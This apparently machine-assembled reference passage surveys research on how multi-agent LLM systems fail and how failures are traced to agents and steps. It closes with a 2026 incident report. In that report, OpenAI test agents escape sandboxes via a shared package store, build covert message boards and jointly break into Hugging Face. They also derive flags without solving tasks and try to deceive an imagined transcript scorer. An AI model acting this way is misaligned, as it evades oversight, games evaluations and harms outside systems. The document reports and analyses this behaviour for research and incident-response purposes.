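The experiments on leaks and broken rules looked for failures that the researchers had defined in advance. Other researchers start with recorded runs, note whatever went wrong, and sort the failures into categories. Some then try to identify which agent caused each failure.

### How researchers build a taxonomy from traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of failures that several later studies use. Six experts developed it from 150 traces using grounded theory, a social science method. They started without a fixed list of failures, described each problem they found, compared it with earlier ones, and merged the descriptions until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure.

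To test the definitions, annotators labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

A language model then used the finished definitions to label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, and Magentic-One, a general-purpose team from Microsoft. The model's labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure. If the model has a 94% chance of getting each label right and its errors are independent, it would get all 14 right on about 42% of traces. The totals are therefore safer to use than the labels on any one trace.

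Cemri and colleagues group the 14 kinds of failure into three categories. System design problems, such as ignoring the task's requirements or repeating steps, make up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% come from misalignment between agents, which includes withholding information and drifting off the task. The other 23.5% concern verification, where the system stops too early, skips a check or approves a wrong result. The percentages are shares of all the failures the model labelled, and one run can have several.

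In one run, an agent in charge of a phone account had the information that the username had to be a phone number but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with something else. In another case, ChatDev wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

The runs used models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all of which are now old. Cemri and colleagues left out Manus, a commercial agent, because its full traces might not be available. The taxonomy therefore describes systems whose records researchers can read, and the types of failure may occur in different proportions in products that hide their messages.

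### What later studies find with newer models

Bad checks, where an agent wrongly approves a result, are still common. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations, using three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, bad checks occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. If half of all runs had failed, between 18% and 35% of the runs with a bad check would still have succeeded, depending on the model.

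An orchestrator can also ignore a good check, which makes the check useless. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents working on programming problems could consult a stronger model. When the agents didn't choose when to consult it, they often ignored its advice.

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) studied teams in which an algorithm chooses the agents' roles and connections from training examples. The teams were trained on one subject and tested on others. A language model sorted the failures in 100 logs, and 59.1% of them involved roles or the flow of information. In one example, an agent assigned to check the earlier work ignored it and solved the problem again. The team's answer can still be right in such a case, because a single agent could find it alone. The paper calls this "illusory coordination".

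A team trained on legal questions got 41.8% of science questions right, slightly more than the 38.9% for a team trained on science. But its score for keeping to its roles was only 22% of what it had been on legal questions. This score is a rough measure, because it compares the wording of each agent's role with that of its output. Across the six subjects, it had almost no correlation with accuracy. Yet the roles did matter, since accuracy dropped by 9 to 19 percentage points when So and colleagues gave the agents roles from another subject. The score therefore probably misses part of the roles' effect.

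*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models, with more than 2,500 runs using Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two GPT-5.6 models and Grok 4.6. The agents work for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller, and each has documents that the others can't see. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 kinds of failure from the traces.

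They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. Lead agents routinely filed their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. This is how the check gets skipped in the supplier case. One agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided", although it had never contacted the agent that had the document.

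These results may not carry over to the supplier assistant, because its agents all work for the same user. But agents that represent rival companies have more reason to check one another's claims than agents on the same team do. If rival agents don't check, it would be optimistic to assume that the consultant's agents do without being explicitly told to.

### Which failures a user could see

The table lists the main failures from both taxonomies. The shares come from Cemri and colleagues. The last two rows come from Shekkizhar and colleagues and have no comparable shares. The other columns are this reference's own interpretation and assume a user who knows her subject well but cannot see the trace.

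| Failure | Share | Visible in the answer? | Visible in side effects? | What only the trace shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the task's requirements | 11.8% | Often, as when a two-page report runs to ten | If the requirement limited an action | Which agent dropped the requirement |
| Ignores its assigned role | 1.5% | No | Rarely | That one agent did another's job |
| Repeats steps | 15.7% | No | If it visits a site or edits a file again | Repetition inside the system |
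| Loses or restarts the conversation | 5.0% | If the answer omits an earlier request | Rarely | What the agent lost, and when |
| Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | No, though the answer may be late | If the extra steps reach outside | Work done after the task was complete |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | If the user spots a wrong assumption | If an agent acts on the assumption | Which agent made the assumption |
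| Drifts off the task | 7.4% | Often | Sometimes | Detours that the orchestrator left out of the report |
| Withholds or ignores information | 2.8% | No | No | What one agent knew and another didn't use |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Rarely | The action, if it reaches outside | The mismatch |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | Often, as a missing part | If an expected action is missing | Why the run ended |
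| Skips a check or checks badly | 17.3% | Only if an error gets through | No | Whether a check ran and what it compared |
| Files before another agent replies | – | No | No | The unanswered request |
| Wrongly reports a document as missing | – | The claim, but not that it is false | No | That another agent had the document |

Only about a quarter of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted were of the three kinds that a user could often see in the answer. A product that writes reports may have a different mix of failures, since many of the traces they studied come from programming and maths. Their taxonomy also has no separate class for private data in messages. Such data stays in the trace until an agent sends it outside the system.

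### What agents tell one another

If a failure starts in a message, knowing what a good message contains would help. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) had five kinds of agent team answer 4,133 questions in maths, general knowledge and programming. Each team had three agents, three rounds of discussion and no tools. Chun and Ahmed ran every team on each of two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, producing 41,330 traces.

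They read 400 of the traces and found five kinds of content: an answer, the reasoning behind it, a verification of that reasoning, a reference to another agent's work, and a statement that the answer hasn't changed. GPT-4o then labelled every sentence in all the traces, agreeing with the human labels 92% of the time on a test sample. Most messages contained reasoning. Verification appeared in 30% to 44% of messages when agents argued opposing sides, but in at most 1.2% when identical agents took turns.

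To find out which content mattered, Chun and Ahmed reran the teams and masked one kind of sentence before the other agents could read it. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that accuracy suffers when reasoning and verification are missing. On maths questions with one of the models, masking the reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 points in a team whose agents took turns in assigned roles, but raised it by 18 points in a team without roles. With the other model, masking verification raised average accuracy on all three kinds of question.

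Some of the reported effects are also too large to be real. In one team that answered general-knowledge questions, only 0.09% of messages referred to another agent's work. Each question produced at most nine messages, so fewer than 1% of the questions could have included such a reference. Yet masking these references reportedly lowered accuracy by 31 points. If the changes are in percentage points, another entry would raise accuracy from 34.9% to 105.3%.

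Chun and Ahmed also tried to repair failures by requiring agents to include reasoning, verification and references, with up to three retries. This recovered up to 86% of cases in one setting, but those were questions that the team had got wrong only with masking. Of the questions that the team had got wrong both with and without masking, the method recovered an average of 4% to 30%, depending on the model and question type. Some of these recoveries may be due to the retries.

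The five categories describe the form of a message and don't distinguish true content from false. When the calculation worker reports $242,000 and shows its sum, the message contains an answer and reasoning, even though the sum leaves out the freight. The runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues are more informative about misleading content. One agent, whose browser tool was switched off, said it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages another way. Other agents tend to accept false claims like this and stop trying.

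### Naming the agent and the step

To fix a failure, a developer needs to know where it began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned finding that point into a task that researchers can score. An agent's mistake is decisive when the run failed but would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that step and the later steps had followed from the correction. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

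By this definition, a run that succeeds has no decisive mistake. The supplier report whose two errors cancelled out has the right total, so Z = 0 and neither error counts as decisive. An operator who wants to study hidden failures has to define failure more broadly, for example by setting Z to 1 whenever an agent leaves out a cost.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One. Three experts identified the responsible agent and step in each run, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They judged what effect a correction would have had without rerunning the systems.

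Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows its accuracy when it wasn't given the correct answer to the original question, as is usual once a system is in use.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
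|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the generated systems, all three methods named the step less accurately than guessing would. Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer, the best score for naming the agent was 53.5%. A different method had the best score for naming the step, 14.2%.

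Accuracy also fell as logs got longer. In Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps, the methods almost never found the step where the mistake happened. They did better when answers close to that step also counted. The method that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of Magentic-One runs.

The methods were more useful when applied to many runs together. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. An operator with thousands of failed runs could use them to decide which agent to improve first, but their results would be poor evidence about one consultant's report.

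### Progress in 2026

Identifying the step that caused a failure is still harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) traces how an error spreads from one step to the next. It reports that its method has the highest step accuracy of those compared on both parts of Who&When, but every method is much less accurate for the step than for the agent. In one test, a language model that screened the log directly identified the right agent in 53% of the Magentic-One failures and the right step in 19%. For the generated systems, the figures were 42% and 29%.

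Other researchers have changed how the model reads the log. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives it a map of the run and lets it open the underlying entries as needed. *CoLFA* (2026) replaces repeated text with references but keeps a separate record each time an agent handles that text. In the supplier case, this could let the model compare what the search worker and the calculation worker each did with the same quote.

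*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted a known error into each, and kept those in which the error made the run fail. The cause of each failure is therefore more certain than in the original dataset, where experts judged it. But the benchmark excludes errors that left the result intact, so a method that scores well on it might still be bad at finding hidden failures.

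A low score may also mean that a failure has more than one reasonable explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models seem bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one cause. This is plausible, since even the experts who labeled Who&When were often unsure. But a guess is more likely to count as correct when a benchmark accepts several causes, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from a benchmark that accepts only one.

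### When only the final text survives

All these methods need the trace. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it by having each agent leave a hidden mark in its text. A language model writes by choosing among likely next words, and each agent has a secret key that raises the chance of some words by too little for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys can check which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text and find where one agent's writing stops and another's begins.

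In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text (counted in tokens) to the right agent. Given text without marks from four agents, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned at most 32% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. An older statistical method that uses no marks reached 73% to 77%, but it compares the text with a profile of each agent's writing, which a user wouldn't have.

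Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't show which agent caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs and repeated the attribution test. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 35–54% to 0–4%, and the marks brought it back to only 22–24%. By comparison, random guessing among the named agents scored 29% on the generated systems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

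The method would help the consultant even less. In these experiments, the surviving text is the agents' own writing, joined together, but the supplier report would mostly carry the orchestrator's mark. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavy rewriting erodes the marks. The operator would also have to install the marks before the run and give an auditor the keys.

### What a complete log leaves open

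Suppose the software firm has the complete trace of the run that leaked the client's name and counts the leak as a failure. The orchestrator and the search worker could each have prevented the leak, so both made a decisive mistake. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the orchestrator is to blame because its mistake came first. But the firm might find it easier to block client names in outgoing queries than to change the orchestrator, and the trace doesn't show which repair would work better.

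*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so an operator who searches the log for errors would miss them. When three additional language models judged the same final answers against the correct ones, they sometimes disagreed about the kind of failure.

Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that a missing log entry can also lead an automatic test to flag a true statement as a fabrication. If the supplier assistant's log left out the checker's file reads, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the line "All figures checked against sources" was false.

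*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to name the earliest failure they can support with evidence from the trace, and warns that a complete record doesn't establish why a run failed. The trace might show that the stalled checker was waiting for a file that the calculation worker had saved under another name. The orchestrator's instruction gave no file name, and the checker never asked for one. Any of the three agents could have prevented the stall. The firm would have to change one message at a time and rerun the system to find out which change would reliably prevent it.

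## Intervention experiments: changing a message to see what depends on it

A trace can show that one agent sent a message and another received it, but not that the message made any difference. The orchestrator might have read the checker's verdict and written the same report it would have written without it. To find out, an experimenter replaces, removes or corrupts the message, keeps the task and all earlier steps the same, and lets the system continue. The experimenter then compares several runs that used the original message with several that used the changed one. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, something later in the run depended on the message.

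Developers can use the same method to test a guess they made from a log. *DoVer* (2025) edits a message at the step where a failure seems to have started, keeps everything before it, and reruns the rest to see whether the outcome changes.

### Reversing the checker's verdict

Suppose the software firm has a trace of the supplier report in which every agent seems to have done its job. The calculation worker included the freight and used the current rate, the checker wrote "All figures match their sources", and the orchestrator then finished the report. The firm restores the run to the moment before the checker's verdict arrives and continues it 20 times with the original verdict and 20 times with the verdict changed to "The total is wrong". All 40 reports give the total as $242,000 and end with "All figures checked against sources."

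Reversing the verdict changed the answer in none of 20 runs, so it would probably change the answer in fewer than about 14% of such runs. Someone reading only the original log would have seen that the check finished on time and that the report agreed with it.

The orchestrator may have ignored the verdict, or it may have reopened the quote, found that the total was right and correctly dismissed the warning. The new traces would show whether it reopened the quote. The firm can also plant a real mistake, such as a total of $252,000, in the calculation worker's file, then compare runs in which the checker reports the mistake with runs in which the firm replaces that report with an all-clear. If the consultant gets $252,000 either way, the check isn't protecting her.

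### Separating the change from chance

A developer who edits a message, restarts the system and gets a better result may have been lucky. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs from three agent toolkits with the model at temperature 0, which is meant to make its word choice as repeatable as possible. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time.

To solve this, they record every response from a model or tool during the first run. In the replay, their software feeds these responses back to the agents up to the chosen step, stopping if a request doesn't match the record. At that step, it applies the change and lets the models run live. With the earlier steps held constant, the same failure recurred 81% of the time.

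The later steps still vary, so the experiment also needs a control that reinserts the original step unchanged. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls this a paired placebo and subtracts the placebo's success rate from that of the changed runs.

The control can change how a result is interpreted. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) replayed runs with a local error either corrected or left in place. For one team design on a set of maths questions, 49.4% of the replays of failed runs succeeded with the error corrected, and 42.1% succeeded with it left in place. On a general-knowledge test, the figures were 42.0% and 1.0%. The correction therefore added 41 points on the general-knowledge test but only 7 on the maths questions, and the 7-point difference could be chance.

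Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven setups in *MASIF*, by 23 to 46 points. Some of that gain may come from knowledge the original agents lacked, because a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections.

Small effects take many reruns to detect. If the checker's message raised the share of correct reports from 70% to 90%, the firm would need about 60 runs with the message and 60 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

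### Planting faults to compare structures

Researchers also introduce mistakes to see which kinds of team handle them best. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. The other intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, altered a fifth of the lines or sentences.

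Average scores fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did best because an agent at the top sees several versions of the answer. This order held for both models and both methods. The sizes of the drops are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams. Each structure also had only two systems, so the differences might come from those particular systems.

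Some planted mistakes improved the results, by up to 12.1% in a system whose agents debate. An obvious mistake could lead another agent to ask for a correction, and the faulty agent would then fix an older mistake as well. So a planted fault can have effects the experimenter didn't intend.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the ranking in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They dropped, delayed, cut short or corrupted messages in 15,882 runs across 100 tasks, such as shopping online and fixing software. Hierarchical teams succeeded in only 3.2% of their runs, about the same as chains (3.3%), while flat teams succeeded in 53.0%.

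But the two studies use "hierarchical" and "flat" for different structures. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team, a supervisor gets its evidence from one worker by one route. Their flat team is a chain with a second route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. Both studies suggest that a team copes better when the deciding agent can get the information in more than one way.

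The experiment's design also explains part of the gap between 53% and 3%. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, where the second route helps. The flat team's success rate was about 66 points higher than the chain's when the message handing over the evidence was lost, but the two rates differed by less than one point when the fault came earlier.

A second route doesn't help if both routes carry the same mistake. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared clean and faulty runs of six team structures with three Qwen models. A factual error given to one agent lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, depending on the model. When the error was in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. If the supplier assistant's orchestrator gave every worker the wrong price, a second calculation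 worker would probably repeat the mistake.

An error in an orchestrator can also spread widely because so many messages pass through it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false claims through several kinds of team and found that the spread was sensitive to errors at such hubs. They counted an agent as adopting a claim only if it relied on the claim, not if it merely mentioned it.

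### Faults that the team absorbs

Later agents can make up for a change. In some website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed information that a tool had returned. Of 110 such runs with a DeepSeek model, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs did not, and all of them failed. An experimenter who looked only at the 74 successes might have concluded that the removed information was unimportant.

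After changing a message, an experimenter has to rerun every later step. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an altered action changes the history behind later decisions, so an experiment that keeps the original later steps can miss the effect on the whole system.

Changing one message may also have no effect because another contains the same fact. The supplier assistant's calculation worker might put the exchange rate both in its summary and in the shared folder, and the orchestrator could use either. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for sets of messages that make a failed run succeed when the experimenter replaces them together. A set qualifies if replacing all of it works in a large enough share of repeated runs and replacing only part of it does not.

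A team can succeed despite a fault and still have a hidden failure. In one of the smaller experiments by Zhou and colleagues, every faulty run of the flat team succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

The system may not detect a fault either. Among failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing, because the rest still looked like a normal message. In one such run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer's text was correct, but the study counted the run as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. Some runs that the study counted as failures would therefore look like successes to a user.

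### When the messages are numbers

Interventions are even more useful when agents exchange their models' internal numbers, because nobody can read those messages. Developers mostly cite higher scores as evidence for these systems, but a score can rise either because the message gave the receiver useful information or because producing and processing any message adds computation.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested these explanations by swapping the message just before it entered the receiving model and keeping everything else the same. The receiver got one of four things:

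- no message
- the sender's message about the current question
- the sender's message about another question from the same test, of similar length
- a message about the current question that the receiver had generated itself, with the same amount of computation

Five measurements come from these settings.

| Measurement | What it compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was right | The message contains information about the sender |
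| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none | Receiving a message changes the predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | Its predictions with the current message and with one about another question | It matters which message arrives |
| Content-attributable gain | Its accuracy with those same two messages | Content about this question helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Its accuracy with the sender's message and with its own | A separate agent helps |

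Positive signaling alone doesn't show that communication worked, since a message can contain information that the receiver never uses. For accuracy, the total effect of a message splits exactly into two parts:

total effect = effect of a message about another question + content-attributable gain

Zhang and Emu applied this to two sizes of the Qwen3 model running LatentMAS, a method in which agents pass on their KV caches. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

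| Test and model | Total effect | Effect of a message about another question | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School maths (GSM8K), 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Science (ARC-C), 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Science (ARC-C), 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500), 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500), 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

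Only the two competition maths results look like substantial gains from communication. For the smaller model, less than half of the gain came from the message's content (6.67 points, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 12.50). For the larger model, the content accounted for 1.88 points, and the interval included zero. A message about a different problem helped the larger model almost as much as the right one.

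On school maths, the smaller model did 5.17 points better with the right message than with a message about another question, and the interval excluded zero. The total effect was still close to zero, because the benefit of the content roughly cancelled out the harm from receiving a message at all. A developer who looked only at the total effect might have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the agents weren't communicating.

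Useful content doesn't necessarily require a second agent. On school maths, the smaller model did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's, though this could be chance. On competition maths, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own (95% interval 2.5 to 20). But the sender's message about another problem worked nearly as well, so the benefit there seems to come more from the sender's messages in general than from what they contain about the problem.

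These experiments are small. The competition maths tests used 60 questions for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, so the larger model's 10-point gain amounts to four questions. The settings with no message or the current message were each run once. Other methods or larger models could give different results.

A more direct test changes a fact that only the sender has and keeps the receiver's own information the same. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with two agents, one that has a table and another that has the position of an item in it. If the experimenter swaps an entry in the table and the second agent's answer changes to match, the new content must have passed between them. The software firm could run the same test by changing the exchange rate, which only the calculation worker sees, from 1.10 to 1.30. If the orchestrator relies on the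 worker's figure, the total in the report should change to $286,000.

### What the experimenter needs

To change a message, the experimenter has to intercept it before the receiver reads it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can plant faults in messages between agents, in calls to the model and in calls to tools. All three require access to the running system. If a provider's servers carry the messages, even the operator may be unable to intervene. A developer using Codex with encrypted instructions might be able to withhold an instruction, but couldn't rewrite it without the key.

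The consultant can change only what she submits. If she alters the price in the quote and the total changes, she learns that the total depends on the price, but not which agent's message carried the price.

Replays also need a safe copy of everything the agents can affect. If the firm reran the supplier request 40 times with live web search, the search worker might send the client's name to an outside site each time. The firm should use an invented client and, if possible, stored copies of the websites. Luan and colleagues also require the experimenter to reset or isolate outside systems, because a database changed by the first run would no longer match the recorded steps.

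The results of even a well-run experiment may not apply to other tasks. In the flat team that Zhou and colleagues studied, corrupting the meaning of a message caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Leaving out part of the message caused 53.0% of the shopping tasks and all of the software repairs to fail. If the software firm found that its orchestrator ignored the checker on supplier reports, it would have to repeat the experiment before concluding the same about contract reviews.

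## Incident reports and a large swarm experiment

Researchers who plant a fault or change a message decide beforehand what to look for. In an incident, the agents do something nobody planned, and people have to work out what happened from whatever records exist. Incident reports are good evidence of what can go wrong but poor evidence of how often it does, because unnoticed incidents go unreported.

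In two incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing built unsanctioned channels. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a swarm of agents had official channels from the start. These three cases show who was in a position to notice a problem inside a large group of agents, and what records that person needed. None of them involved a product with customers, so they don't show how a system like the supplier assistant usually behaves.

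### How isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared one service, a store from which agents could install software packages.

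From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents, many for days. Some had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task noticed that others were using the same store. It asked them for help by putting its message in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The supplier assistant's workers might have improvised a similar channel with file names.

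Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The swarm also acquired something like an orchestrator. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. OpenAI had not designed the test to have an orchestrator or workers, so an auditor who asked for a diagram would have seen only separate agents.

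### What the score would have shown

The output of an ExploitGym run is the flag. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out flags without solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting such a flag. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the agents were very good at hacking the test programs.

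The agents didn't know that the test was output-only. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would go through their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They put a lot of effort into deceiving this imagined scorer. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying the models were trying to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own post-mortem in July, also wrote that the models were looking for answers. No one could determine the motive from Hugging Face's logs, because an agent might download the same private dataset for either purpose. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' messages and private reasoning, which are better evidence of purpose, although they read only summaries of much of this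 material.

The agents' mistake also matters for trace-level tests, because an agent that expects someone to judge its trace has a reason to interfere with it. An operator that starts scoring traces should therefore keep them where the agents have no write access.

### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem well before the attack. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's public statements.

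| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using such a board a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
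| 4–5 July | The package store failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had broken in, but didn't know which model it ran on | On 17 July, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company | The two companies compared records, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |

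On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the responders found the message board and the test the agents were running, but they lacked a reason to treat the discovery as an emergency. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

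Replacing the store erased the old messages, but a new board appeared within about two days. OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier board existed, and thinks this training reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels. Deleting a hidden channel may not solve the problem, since the next run may use the same model.

Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its servers but could not identify it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Early press accounts of its findings describe "the agent", in the singular, moving through the company's systems. A swarm of hundreds of agents can look like one busy attacker to investigators who see only its side effects.

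OpenAI and Hugging Face needed each other's evidence to make the connection. OpenAI found credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Losing them greatly weakened the attack, but they didn't stop because anyone had caught it. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since the agents hadn't been discussing when their budgets would run out. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

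### What three investigators could do in six days

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the incident. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

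They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They could not query the internal model that had driven most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

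OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could state whether anything important was missing. One marked gap concerns how the main model was trained and used, so readers know that information is missing but not whether it would change their view of the incident.

Several subjects were out of scope:

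- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample overrepresents agents that took part in the attack, so it can't show what share of the agents on the board took part. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not those agents had attacked anyone.

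The investigators could not have read all this material themselves. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so each investigator might have finished one transcript in the six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in usage, and checked samples by hand.

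GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors they did not catch for some time and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have noticed any. An operator that asks a model to audit its traces faces the same problem on a smaller scale, especially if that model also wrote them.

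Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford thinks the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the labs' goodwill for access, so they have to weigh how hard they can press.

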